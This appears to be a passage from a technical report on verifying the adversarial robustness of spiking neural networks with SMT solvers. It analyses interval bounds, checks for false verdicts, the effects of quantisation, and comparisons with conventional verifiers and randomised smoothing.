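One reason to use a solver for sigma-delta networks is that their frame budget allows real-valued changes. Das measured how much interval bounds speed up the solver. He built sequences of MNIST digits by starting with one image and repeatedly adding the most similar image from a pool of 1,000, replacing each image in the pool as he used it. He trained networks for windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 frames, with accuracies of 92.32%, 92.71%, 93.85% and 94.77%. He does not state how many neurons they have.

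Das checked ten sequences for each setting with Z3 alone and again with the bounds added. Each check had a one-hour limit and ran on a machine with 128 GB of memory. In the first test, the attacker could drop whole frames. Where the two results differ, an arrow in the table separates the result without bounds from the result with them.

| Window | Stated limit | Frames that may change | Robust | Not robust | Timed out | Mean time without bounds | Mean time with bounds |
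|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 21.4 s | 21.2 s |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 84.3 s | 24.1 s |
| 4 | 30% | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 82.9 s | 24.3 s |
| 4 | 40% | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 83.0 s | 23.7 s |
| 8 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 85.9 s | 85.1 s |
| 8 | 20% | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 166.2 s | 141.7 s |
| 8 | 30% | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 241.8 s | 163.5 s |
| 8 | 40% | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 342.6 s | 264.8 s |
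| 16 | 10% | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 314.5 s | 277.3 s |
| 16 | 20% | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 328.9 s | 277.7 s |
| 16 | 30% | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 427.0 s | 339.0 s |
| 16 | 40% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 580.5 s | 341.8 s |
| 32 | 10% | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 219.2 s | 149.7 s |
| 32 | 20% | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 635.7 s | 541.8 s |
| 32 | 30% | 10 | 0 | 1 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 3,271.0 s | 2,660.0 s |
| 32 | 40% | 13 | 0 | 0 → 2 | 10 → 8 | – | 3,096.5 s |

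Das writes only that he rounded fractional values. The third column assumes he rounded to the nearest whole number, because always rounding up or always rounding down would make 10% and 20% the same test in a window of four frames, and their verdicts differ.

With the bounds, the solver ran 1.0 to 3.5 times as fast. The three large gains all come from the four-frame window. Das writes that the speed-up grows with longer windows and more complex perturbations, but elsewhere in his results it never exceeds about 1.7.

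Two further tests allowed smaller changes. In one, the attacker could blank part of a frame, and in the other, the attacker could change a limited number of pixels by a limited amount. Adding up all the settings for which Das tabulates results gives these totals, again without and with bounds:

| Test | Windows | Checks | Robust | Not robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped frames | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 160 | 113 → 113 | 28 → 31 | 19 → 16 |
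| Partly blanked frames | 4, 8 | 320 | 312 → 313 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 2 |
| Limited pixel changes | 4, 8 | 640 | 623 → 627 | 2 → 3 | 15 → 10 |
| All | | 1,120 | 1,048 → 1,053 | 34 → 39 | 38 → 28 |

With the bounds, the solver settled ten of the 38 checks that had timed out, finding five robust and an attack in the other five. In every setting, it found at least as many attacks with the bounds as without them. This is further evidence that the bounds in the program don't have the sign error that the printed ones do.

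With limited pixel changes, every check on 16 or 32 frames timed out, with or without bounds. With four frames, the time depended heavily on how much the attacker could change. When the attacker could alter 10% of the pixels in one frame by 10%, Z3 without bounds took 525 seconds on average. When those limits rose to 25% of the pixels and 40%, all ten checks without bounds timed out, and adding bounds allowed only one of them to finish.

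### How far to trust the speed-up

The bounded version was faster in 109 of the 110 settings that have an average for both versions, so the bounds almost certainly help. The size of the gain is less certain, because the times also vary for reasons the stated limits do not explain. Limits of 20% and 30% both allow two dropped frames in an eight-frame window, so the two tests should be identical, but without bounds one took 166 seconds and the other 242. That difference is larger than most of the measured gains.

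The test with partly blanked frames raises the same doubt. When the budget rose from 20% to 30% of the frames, the checks without bounds took 45% to 97% longer, although 20% and 30% round to the same number of frames in both windows. Either the program handles the percentages differently in that test, or something other than the budget affected the times.

The averages also leave out timeouts. With ten of 32 frames dropped, Z3 settled one sequence without bounds and two with them, so the reported speed-up of 1.2 compares averages over different sets of sequences. This can understate the benefit of the bounds, because settling an extra hard case close to the one-hour limit raises the average of the version that settled it. Counting how many checks each version finishes within the hour avoids this problem.

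A modest gain is to be expected because these bounds start from the full range of values an input may take, rather than the small range around the original frames. This makes them wide, so they rule out little. Bounds that use the original frames would be tighter, but nobody has timed them on these networks.

### What the robust verdicts cover

In the first row of the dropped-frames table, 10% of four frames rounds to zero, so the attacker could change nothing and the ten robust verdicts are not evidence that the network is robust. The same rounding affects 16 settings in the test with limited pixel changes. Each took about 221 seconds, with or without bounds and whatever the pixel limits, as one would expect if the attacker had nothing to change. If the rounding also applies to partly blanked frames, 210 of the 1,053 robust verdicts are true by definition.

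Many of the others may follow from the majority vote over the frames. If all eight frames of a window have the same label, an attacker who replaces three of them with any pictures still leaves five votes for that label. A verifier could count the votes first and use the solver only for sequences with a smaller lead.

The vote also complicates Das's conclusion that longer windows make sigma-delta networks more robust. A limit of 40% lets the attacker change half of a four-frame window, but only 37.5% of a window of eight or 16 frames. The eight-frame and 16-frame windows also have the same verdicts, six robust and four not. The checks found fewer attacks with 32 frames, but only because most of the checks timed out. The best support for the conclusion is that changing a quarter of the frames overturned six of ten decisions with four frames and none with eight.

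The unsettled checks with 32 frames may not have needed a solver. If every dropped frame is blank, the frame-by-frame vote count from the previous section requires only the label of each original frame and the label of a blank frame in each position, which takes at most 64 single-frame runs. This shortcut does not apply if the solver could replace a dropped frame with any picture, as the stated pixel limits of 100% would allow.

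## Checking a verdict before relying on it

A mistake in the formula can produce a wrong SAT or UNSAT verdict. SAT comes with an attack that anyone can run to check it, but UNSAT doesn't, so a false "robust" verdict looks the same as a true one. Five checks catch most of the faults described so far, starting with those that take the least work.

### Five checks

The first check is to run every counterexample on the network program that will be deployed. The altered input must lie within the budget, and the decision must change. This catches formulas that leave the solver too much freedom, such as one that doesn't connect the layers or one that lets the solver choose a frame's label. If replays fail only when two classes tie, the formula and the program probably break ties differently. With real-valued inputs, the solver may return an exact fraction such as 1/3, which the program has to round.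 Rounding alone can make an attack fail if it needs the exact value.

The next check removes the attack condition and keeps everything else. The solver should return SAT, because the unaltered input is within the budget and the network gives some output for it. If it returns UNSAT, the constraints contradict each other, and every robustness query on that image will also return UNSAT. This check would reveal the empty intervals in Das's printed bound. Each image needs its own check because bounds and budgets can differ between images. A companion test restores the attack condition and sets the budget to zero. The solver should then return UNSAT, unless the original output is tied.

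The third check fixes the unaltered input in the model and compares every potential and spike with a simulation. The first disagreement usually points to the fault. If the potentials match until a neuron spikes, the likely cause is the reset. If a layer's spikes are right but one step late, the likely cause is the delay. At least one test input should bring a neuron exactly to its threshold, because "greater than" and "at least" give different results only there. With the input still fixed, the solver should then search for a solution in which at least one spike differs from the simulation. If it finds one, the constraints don't fully determine the network's behavior, even if the first solution matched.

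Derived bounds need their own test, because a bound can hold for the unaltered input and fail for an altered one. One test is to simulate random inputs from within the budget and check that every bounded quantity stays between its limits. A single breach proves the bound wrong, but finding none is weak evidence that it's right. If only one of an MNIST image's 3,920 single flips breaks a bound, 1,000 random flips will find it less than a quarter of the time. Adding inputs chosen to push a quantity toward each limit, for example by deleting the spike with the largest positive weight, makes the test stronger. The solver can settle the question by checking, with the derived bounds removed, whether the quantity can leave its limits. UNSAT proves that it can't, at least in the model.

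A wrong bound does the most harm when the solver can't finish without it. In Das's experiments, the solver returned 1,053 robust verdicts with bounds and 1,048 without them. If the 1,048 sequences are all among the 1,053, wrong bounds could have produced at most five of the robust verdicts.

A final check is to compare the solver with enumeration on networks small enough for both. Four inputs and three time steps give only 4,096 spike trains, so a program can try them all on hundreds of networks with random weights. The comparison can expose a fault in any part of the formula, provided the two methods share as little code as possible.

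Seong and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same totals of robust and non-robust images, but totals can match even when the verdicts on individual images differ. Comparing the verdicts image by image is safer. All their comparisons also used Δ = 1, where the only smaller shift is no shift at all, so these comparisons could not have revealed that the search as printed skips smaller shifts.

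### A wrong bound on one neuron

The neuron from the earlier Z3 program shows how a false verdict can pass some of these checks. It has threshold 1 and no leak. Input A has weight 0.6 and spikes at all three steps, while input B has weight −0.5 and does not spike. This time the attacker controls only B and may add one spike. The property to verify is that the neuron spikes at step 2.

Without an attack, the potential at step 2 is 1.2. An added spike from B at step 1 or 2 lowers it to 0.7, so the correct limits are 0.7 and 1.2. A programmer who forgets to swap the ends for the negative weight gets a lower limit of 1.2 and an upper limit of 0.7. If both go into the query, the second check fails at once. But suppose the programmer adds only the lower limit, reasoning that a lower limit is all one needs to prove that a neuron spikes. These lines continue the earlier program:

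```python
net.add(A1, A2, A3)               # the attacker cannot change A
net.add(v2 >= Q(6, 5))            # wrong lower limit

def ask(*query):
    net.push()
    net.add(*query)
    print(net.check())
    net.pop()

ask(Not(s2))                      # unsat: the false "robust" verdict
ask()                             # sat: the model has a solution
ask(Not(B1), Not(B2), Not(B3))    # sat: so does the unaltered input
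ask(B1)                           # unsat: an allowed input has none
```

There is no counterexample to replay. The model has a solution, and its potentials for the unaltered input match the simulation. The fourth check reveals the fault, because two of the three possible altered inputs give a potential of 0.7 at step 2, well below the supposed lower limit of 1.2. The last query also reveals it, because the solver finds no solution for an allowed input, whereas a correct model has a solution for every allowed input.

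With the limit corrected to 0.7, the first query returns SAT, and replaying the attack confirms that the output spike moves to step 3. Enumerating the inputs would also have caught the error, because there are only four.

### From the model to the chip

These checks compare the formula with a program, but a chip may compute something different. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* uses real arithmetic, which represents a weight of 0.8 exactly. A chip with fixed-point arithmetic rounds every number to a whole multiple of a small unit, such as 1/256.

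Rounding can add or remove a spike. The leaky neuron in this report's first table has threshold 1, β = 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.5. At step 4 its potential is exactly 1.0, so it spikes. The next table repeats the calculation with the weights rounded to the nearest unit, and drops any fraction of a unit when the leak halves the potential.

| Fractional bits | Weight of A as stored | Potential at step 4 | Spike? |
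|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/8 | 7/8 | no |
| 4 | 13/16 | 16/16 | yes |
| 5 | 26/32 | 32/32 | yes |
| 6 | 51/64 | 63/64 | no |
| 7 | 102/128 | 127/128 | no |
| 8 | 205/256 | 256/256 | yes |

More bits don't reliably help, because the neuron spikes when the format rounds 0.8 up and stays silent when it rounds 0.8 down. This example deliberately puts the neuron at its threshold, but rounding could plausibly also flip the output of the near-threshold neurons that Wang and colleagues found vulnerable to attack.

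In floating-point arithmetic, which ordinary computers use, the order of addition matters too. Suppose three spikes arrive with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. In standard double precision, adding the weights in that order gives exactly 1, but adding them in reverse gives 0.9999999999999999. A neuron with threshold 1 spikes only in the first case. Whole-number addition avoids this problem unless a running total exceeds the range the hardware can store. If a chip caps totals at 127, then 100 + 100 − 120 gives 7, but 100 − 120 + 100 gives 80.

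Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that current verifiers for conventional networks may correctly bound a network's exact output without bounding what the deployed program computes. To mislead verifiers, they built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The result shows what a malicious supplier could do, but it is little evidence of how often an honestly trained network would violate a property proved for it.

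Spike delays can also change which attacks matter. In Seong and colleagues' five-step model, only input spikes at steps 0 and 1 can affect the decision, because each layer adds a delay. On a chip that passes spikes on within the same step, input spikes up to step 3 could affect the decision. An attacker might then change the decision by moving a black pixel's spike from step 4 to step 3, a change that has no effect in the model.

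The input encoder can also differ. If the model rounds spike times to the nearest step and the chip rounds them down, many pixels will spike one step earlier on the chip. Two such shifts are enough to put the chip's input outside a budget of Δ = 1. The safest reference input is therefore a recording of the chip encoder's output spikes. The third check should then use the chip, or a simulator that reproduces its arithmetic exactly. Seong et al. and Das ran their experiments on ordinary computers, so their results can't show how often a neuromorphic chip would match the model.

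### What rounding did to a conventional network

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner measured how often a verdict stays the same after quantisation, the conversion of a network to low-precision numbers. They trained a conventional MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, then converted it to fixed-point formats of 6 to 10 bits. For 300 test images, they checked whether changing each pixel by at most one brightness level (two levels for the last 100 images) could make the network misclassify the image.

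They verified the original with Reluplex, which uses real arithmetic, and the converted versions with Boolector, an SMT solver that can reproduce fixed-point arithmetic bit by bit. At least one check timed out on 56 images, which left 244:

| Bits | Robust only before conversion | Robust only after conversion | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under every allowed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
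| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| Original | – | – | 94.7% | 91.4% |

At six bits, relying on the original network's proof would have been a mistake for 61 of the 244 images. Most of this loss occurred because the six-bit network misread many more images even without an attack, which an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed. Accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points without an attack and by 21.7 under attack.

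The few disagreements at higher precision are easier to miss. Giacobbe and colleagues also found images that were robust at seven bits but not at nine or ten, so a proof for one format doesn't cover a finer one. One in five attacks found on the original network failed on the ten-bit version, although that is only about four attacks.

Exact verification took a median of 18 minutes at six bits and almost nine hours at ten. Z3, which most of the spiking studies use, timed out even at six bits, though faster verifiers for quantised networks now exist.

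Rounding could do more damage in a spiking network because a small error can add or remove a whole spike, and the membrane potential can carry the error into later steps.

But spikes are exactly 0 or 1, so the chip has nothing to round between layers. Neurons without leak only add stored weights and subtract the threshold. For these neurons, a verifier that uses the chip's rounded weights and threshold as constants will get exactly the chip's results, even in real arithmetic, if no total overflows. Giacobbe and colleagues also assume no overflow. This approach would work for the plain integrate-and-fire networks that Seong and colleagues verified. For leaky neurons, the formula must also reproduce the rounding after each leak, for example with the `ToInt` function from the sigma-delta program.

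### What a few verified images say about the rest

Whether a set of proofs says anything about other inputs depends on how the researchers chose the ones they verified. Suppose they draw n images at random and a share p of all images is not robust. The chance that all n turn out robust is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the non-robust share:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The same reasoning gives limits for samples with some failures:

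| Images checked | Not robust | 95% upper limit on the non-robust share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 14 | 0 | 19% |
| 14 | 1 | 30% |
| 14 | 3 | 47% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Even with 14 robust verdicts out of 14, almost one image in five could still be vulnerable. The true share may be far lower, but the sample is too small to tell. An attacker who can choose which image to alter may need only one vulnerable image, so even a 1% share could matter.

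The 19% limit may not apply to Seong and colleagues' results, because they call their 14 inputs "fixed" and do not say they drew them at random. One cannot pool the results from their seven larger networks into a sample of 98 either, because each network has its own share of vulnerable images. Das's 1,053 robust verdicts likewise come from only ten sequences per setting, and many settings test the same network.

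Excluding timeouts can also bias a sample. Giacobbe and colleagues left out the 56 images on which a check timed out, and images that are hard to verify may be easier to attack. Counting every timeout as not robust gives a cautious estimate.

Seong and colleagues made non-robust images robust by retraining networks on the altered inputs, with the original predictions as the correct answers. After such training, the verified images no longer represent the rest, so any new estimate needs fresh images.

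### What to report

A claim of robustness should be no wider than the proof behind it. To let others judge and repeat the work, a report should state:

- the neuron model, including the leak, reset, delay and number of steps, and whether a neuron spikes when its potential equals the threshold;
- whether the weights are those from training or the rounded ones on the device, and what the device does on overflow;
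- the input encoder, with its random seed or the recorded spike trains;
- the perturbation budget in whole numbers, and the rule for ties;
- how the researchers chose the inputs, how many the network read correctly, and how many were robust, not robust or unsettled;
- the solver, its version and time limit, and which verdicts depend on derived bounds;
- the code, and the results of the five checks.

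## How this compares with verifying conventional networks

Reluplex, the solver that Giacobbe and colleagues ran on their unquantised network, appeared in 2017. The SMT encoding of spiking networks that uses a yes-or-no variable at every time step came six years later. Reluplex's successors can now prove properties of networks with millions of parameters, while the published SMT checks of spiking classifiers have covered at most 20 hidden neurons. Both the networks and the tools contribute to this difference in scale.

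### How verifiers handle a ReLU

If every ReLU is fixed to either output zero or pass its input on, the whole network is linear and the property is easy to check. Verification is hard because there are so many combinations of these settings.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It first ignores the ReLUs and finds values that satisfy the linear equations. It then repairs, one at a time, the neurons whose output is not the ReLU of their input, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Its successor, Marabou, builds on this approach.

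Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided ReLU a yes-or-no variable a, much as Gupta and colleagues did for negative potentials. If the input x lies between a negative limit L and a positive limit U, four inequalities define the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ x − L·(1 − a)

The constraints give y = x when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The limits L and U take the place of the large constant M, and tighter limits leave the solver less to search.

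Linear bound propagation first encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines instead of treating its two cases exactly. The upper line rises from 0 at x = L to U at x = U, and the lower line is y = αx, with α anywhere from 0 to 1. The verifier combines these lines layer by layer to bound the output. If the bounds are too loose, it splits a neuron into its two cases and computes new bounds for each.

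For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a network computes ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5). Its highest output is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6.

| Method | Upper limit on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.0 |
| Straight lines, α = 1 for the second ReLU | 3.0 |
| Straight lines, best choice (α = 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Straight lines after splitting the first ReLU | 0.5 |

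The choice of α makes a large difference, but even the best α is not enough without splitting the first ReLU into two cases. When x is negative, both ReLUs output zero. Otherwise, the first ReLU equals x, and α = 0.5 gives a limit of exactly 0.5. The verifier does not have to split the second ReLU.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this on a graphics processor. The α refers to the slopes, which it adjusts to tighten the bounds, and the β to its method of including the splits in the bound calculation. For smaller networks, it can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

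### Competition results beside spiking results

An annual competition tests such tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first in the main track, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It ran on a machine with one graphics processor and 128 GB of memory.

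The first six rows below give its results on selected problem sets. The last three are Z3's results from Seong and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What may change | Time limit per check | Proved | Violation found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | all inputs, within set ranges | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers, 7 hidden layers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | pixel values | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
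| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | pixel values | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | every value, by 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all of them | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | every value, by 1 to 15 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
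| Spiking, MNIST, 10 hidden neurons, rate | 7,900 | 3,920 bits | one flipped spike | almost 3 days | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Spiking, FashionMNIST, 10 hidden neurons, rate | 7,900 | 3,920 bits | one flipped spike | about 42 hours | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Spiking, MNIST, 20 hidden neurons, temporal | 15,900 | 784 spike times | one spike, by one step | none stated (proofs averaged 4.7 hours) | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The conventional networks are much larger, and the verifier had minutes instead of days. But parameter counts exaggerate the gap, because the number of neurons the allowed changes leave undecided matters more. A very small change may leave few undecided even in VGG16, and Ladner and colleagues do not state how much the VGG16 pixel values could change.

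The Relusplitter problem set shows this directly. It uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 94.

Splitting neurons also matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for attacks and computed linear bounds but never split a neuron. It produced 544 proofs on the main track, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN, although it also ran without a graphics processor.

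Conventional verification still has limits. Before the competition, one team ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for image classifiers trained to be provably robust, and 2,994 remained unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. The competition used 60 problems from this set, chosen to include many difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN resolved 38 of them.

The scores also don't guarantee that every proof is right. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 proofs, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. A false proof loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had already removed most images with a known attack. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that its extra proofs are sound.

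### What a jump costs

A ReLU is continuous, so the error from bounding it between two lines shrinks as its input range narrows. A spiking neuron's output jumps at the threshold, so when the bounds don't settle whether it fires, the error is always a whole spike, however narrow the range.

The table gives the largest vertical distance between the tightest upper and lower bounds, for an input range centred on the kink or the threshold:

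| Width of the input range | ReLU | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 1 |

This affects how a verifier can refine its bounds. When a network has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the verifier can divide the input range instead of splitting neurons. Each halving roughly halves the error at a ReLU whose sign is undecided, but the error at a spiking neuron stays at a full spike until the bounds on its potential no longer contain the threshold. Splitting neurons works equally well for both types, because each case is then linear. S-CROWN supplies linear bounds for spikes, but Liang and colleagues used it for training and did not add neuron splitting.

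A spiking network also has more choices to split on, one for each neuron at each time step. The seven-layer classifiers in the table have 1,750 ReLUs. A spiking network of the same shape would have 8,750 choices over five time steps and 17,500 over ten.

But the spiking networks that Z3 was slow to verify have only 100 possible spikes (ten hidden neurons and ten outputs over five steps), compared with 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network. ACAS Xu is easier in one respect, since it has five inputs instead of 3,920. Even so, the number of possible spikes or ReLUs alone cannot explain why α,β-CROWN takes seconds and Z3 takes hours.

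With spike inputs, a verifier can try every altered input if the attacker's budget is small. This advantage comes from the small budget as much as from the spikes. If an attacker may change one pixel of an 8-bit MNIST image to any other value, there are only 199,920 altered images, and a program can try those too. But if each of the 784 pixels may stay the same or move one level up or down, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images, too many to try.

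### Binarised networks

Binarised networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are +1 or −1, are the conventional networks most similar to spiking networks. A binarised neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so its output jumps at the threshold, as a spiking neuron's does. But it has no memory and makes this comparison only once per input.

With such simple weights, the comparison only requires counting. Suppose a neuron has five inputs with weights +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, and outputs +1 when the sum is positive. This happens exactly when at least three of these statements are true: inputs 1, 2 and 4 are each +1, and inputs 3 and 5 are each −1. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, can use this condition directly, without arithmetic on real numbers.

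Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) write in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that earlier SAT-based work verified binarised networks "of decent size", but that such networks are not very common in practice. A spiking network with ordinary weights does not reduce to plain counting, but if it has no leak and its weights are rounded to whole numbers, its threshold tests become weighted counts.

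The competition results are less encouraging. No tool proved robustness on any of the 45 traffic-sign problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. The networks may be easy to attack, leaving little to prove. The problems also come from only nine images, each tested with five budgets, and an attack that works within one budget also works within every larger one. The nine unsettled problems could, for example, be the nine images at the smallest budget. If the networks are robust on any of these, the tools failed to prove it within eight minutes.

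### Quantised networks and range analysis

Quantised networks have jumps too, because rounding makes their outputs change in steps. Henzinger and colleagues verified fixed-point networks that also cap each neuron's output. They started from Giacobbe and colleagues' bit-by-bit encoding.

Their main addition is to pass intervals through the network before calling the solver. They use the results to simplify the formula in two ways:

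- They remove cases that cannot occur. Suppose a neuron's output cannot fall below 0 or exceed 63. If its rounded sum lies between 5 and 40, neither limit applies, and a plain equation replaces both tests. If the sum lies between −10 and 40, only the test at zero remains.
- They store each number in as few bits as possible. A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers needs 23 bits in the worst case. If the intervals show that it lies between −100 and 200, nine are enough.

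A separate simplification reuses multiplications. Once the formula contains 3x, for example, it can obtain 6x by shifting the bits one place.

They tested this on a 6-bit MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 52,650 parameters. The solver, Boolector, calls a SAT solver, and they also replaced the original one with a newer one. The table shows how many checks finished:

| Largest change per pixel | Checks | Original encoding | Original encoding, newer SAT solver | New encoding, newer SAT solver |
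|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time fell from 8,803 seconds to 5, hence the claimed speedup of over three orders of magnitude. Part of this gain comes from the newer SAT solver, which alone reduced the median to 2,798 seconds. With the same SAT solver, the new encoding was about 560 times as fast by the median and 44 times by the mean. These figures exclude checks that timed out, and they probably understate the new encoding's benefit because it finished many harder checks.

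Henzinger and colleagues switched off each technique in turn to see which mattered. The full method settled 318 of the 391 checks. It settled 316 without the reuse of multiplications and 315 without the shorter numbers. Without the removal of impossible cases it settled only 88, fewer than the 115 settled by the original encoding with the newer SAT solver. Almost all of the gain therefore came from using intervals to remove impossible cases.

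Intervals can remove choices for spiking neurons in the same way. Until one of a neuron's spikes becomes uncertain, flipping a single input can change the neuron's potential by at most its largest absolute input weight. In an MNIST classifier, where each first-layer neuron has 784 inputs, that change may often be too small to move the potential across the threshold. In that case, intervals could determine most of the spikes before the solver starts. None of the spiking studies above measured how many spikes intervals can determine.

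Das's results are a reason for caution, because his bounds sped Z3 up by a factor of at most 3.5. But his bounds are wide, and he adds them to the formula as constraints without removing any cases. Henzinger and colleagues instead delete the cases that their intervals rule out.

### Rate encoding as randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's neurons. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer. Two similar images often produce the same noisy copy, so their answer frequencies cannot differ much.

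Mukhoty and colleagues noticed that a rate encoder already adds such noise. The smoothed classifier returns the network's most likely answer over all the spike trains the encoder could draw.

With one time step, each pixel spikes at most once, with probability equal to its brightness. If the original and altered images are encoded using the same random numbers, raising a pixel's brightness by 0.1 changes whether it spikes, and therefore can change the network's output, in at most 10% of draws. These limits add up across pixels, so a total change of d can lower the leading class's probability by at most d and raise the runner-up's by at most d. The leading class therefore remains the most probable as long as d is less than half the gap between the two.

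In the usual form of smoothing, the designer adds Gaussian noise and chooses its strength, so the guarantee can cover changes of any size. With a rate encoder, the designer cannot choose the strength of the noise.

To certify an image, Mukhoty and colleagues run the network on ten random spike trains to pick the likely class. They then run it on 100 more to find a lower limit p on that class's probability, with a 1% chance of error. If p is below 0.5, the method gives no answer. Otherwise, they apply their bound from the section on interval bounds, replacing half the gap between the top two classes with p − 0.5.

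The table gives the share of images that networks with four time steps classified correctly and that the method could certify. The accuracies without attack are based on ten random spike trains per image. One brightness level is 1/255.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Certified for a total change of 0.24 levels | Certified for 1.06 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.22% | 72.48% | 37.01% |
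| CIFAR-100 | 55.27% | 41.80% | 18.49% |
| ImageNet-100 | 64.18% | 51.38% | 24.52% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.70% | 81.67% | 41.18% |

Only the last column covers a change that is possible in an 8-bit image, and an image counts there only if p is at least 0.95. With 100 runs, p is 0.955 if they all agree and about 0.935 if one disagrees. The last column therefore counts only images on which every run agreed, and more runs per image might certify more images.

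Ordinary attacks make much larger changes than the certificate covers. When an attacker could change every CIFAR-10 value by up to eight levels, a rate-encoded network without special training classified 37.7% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for a network that received pixel values directly. The certificate therefore does not explain this result. Some of the difference may arise because the attack is weaker against the rate-encoded network. The random encoder has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to replace it with an approximation, as with the spike function.

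An SMT proof about one spike train has no chance of error within the model. The certificate covers the image rather than one spike train, but its 1% error rate applies to each image, so up to 100 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The certificate also protects only the most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.6, a device that encodes the image once will give a different answer 40% of the time.

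In return, smoothing scales to larger networks. Certifying an image takes 110 runs of the network, regardless of what its neurons do, so Mukhoty and colleagues could certify deep convolutional networks far beyond what any published SMT encoding of a spiking network has handled. Conventional verifiers sometimes give up certainty for scale too. Ladner and colleagues describe two tools, NNV and n2v, that include a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks.

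### A harder problem or younger tools?

Spiking networks may be inherently harder to verify because of their jumps, their stored potential and the extra choices at each step. Liang and colleagues had to adapt conventional bounds for such reasons, but the need to adapt them does not show that the adapted versions must be slow.

Finding a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and also for spiking networks if the input to the problem lists every time step. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Checking an attack takes only one run of the network. To see why finding one can be hard, take a neuron with threshold 1, bias 1 and weights 1, 1 and −1 for inputs a, b and c. It fails to spike only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so it computes "a or b or not c". An output neuron can be set to spike only when many such neurons spike together. Finding input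 spikes that make the output neuron spike then means solving 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete, and suggest that this partly explains why tools for quantised networks lag behind. But their proof uses numbers with exponentially many bits. If every number has eight bits, a proposed attack can be checked quickly by running the network, so the problem is in NP. They also note that their theorem allows more complex properties than most applications need. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that real quantised networks are harder to verify, and it does not cover spiking networks.

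The history of ACAS Xu supports the view that tools matter more. The first checks of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within 116 seconds each, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. The networks were the same, though faster hardware accounts for some of the speedup.

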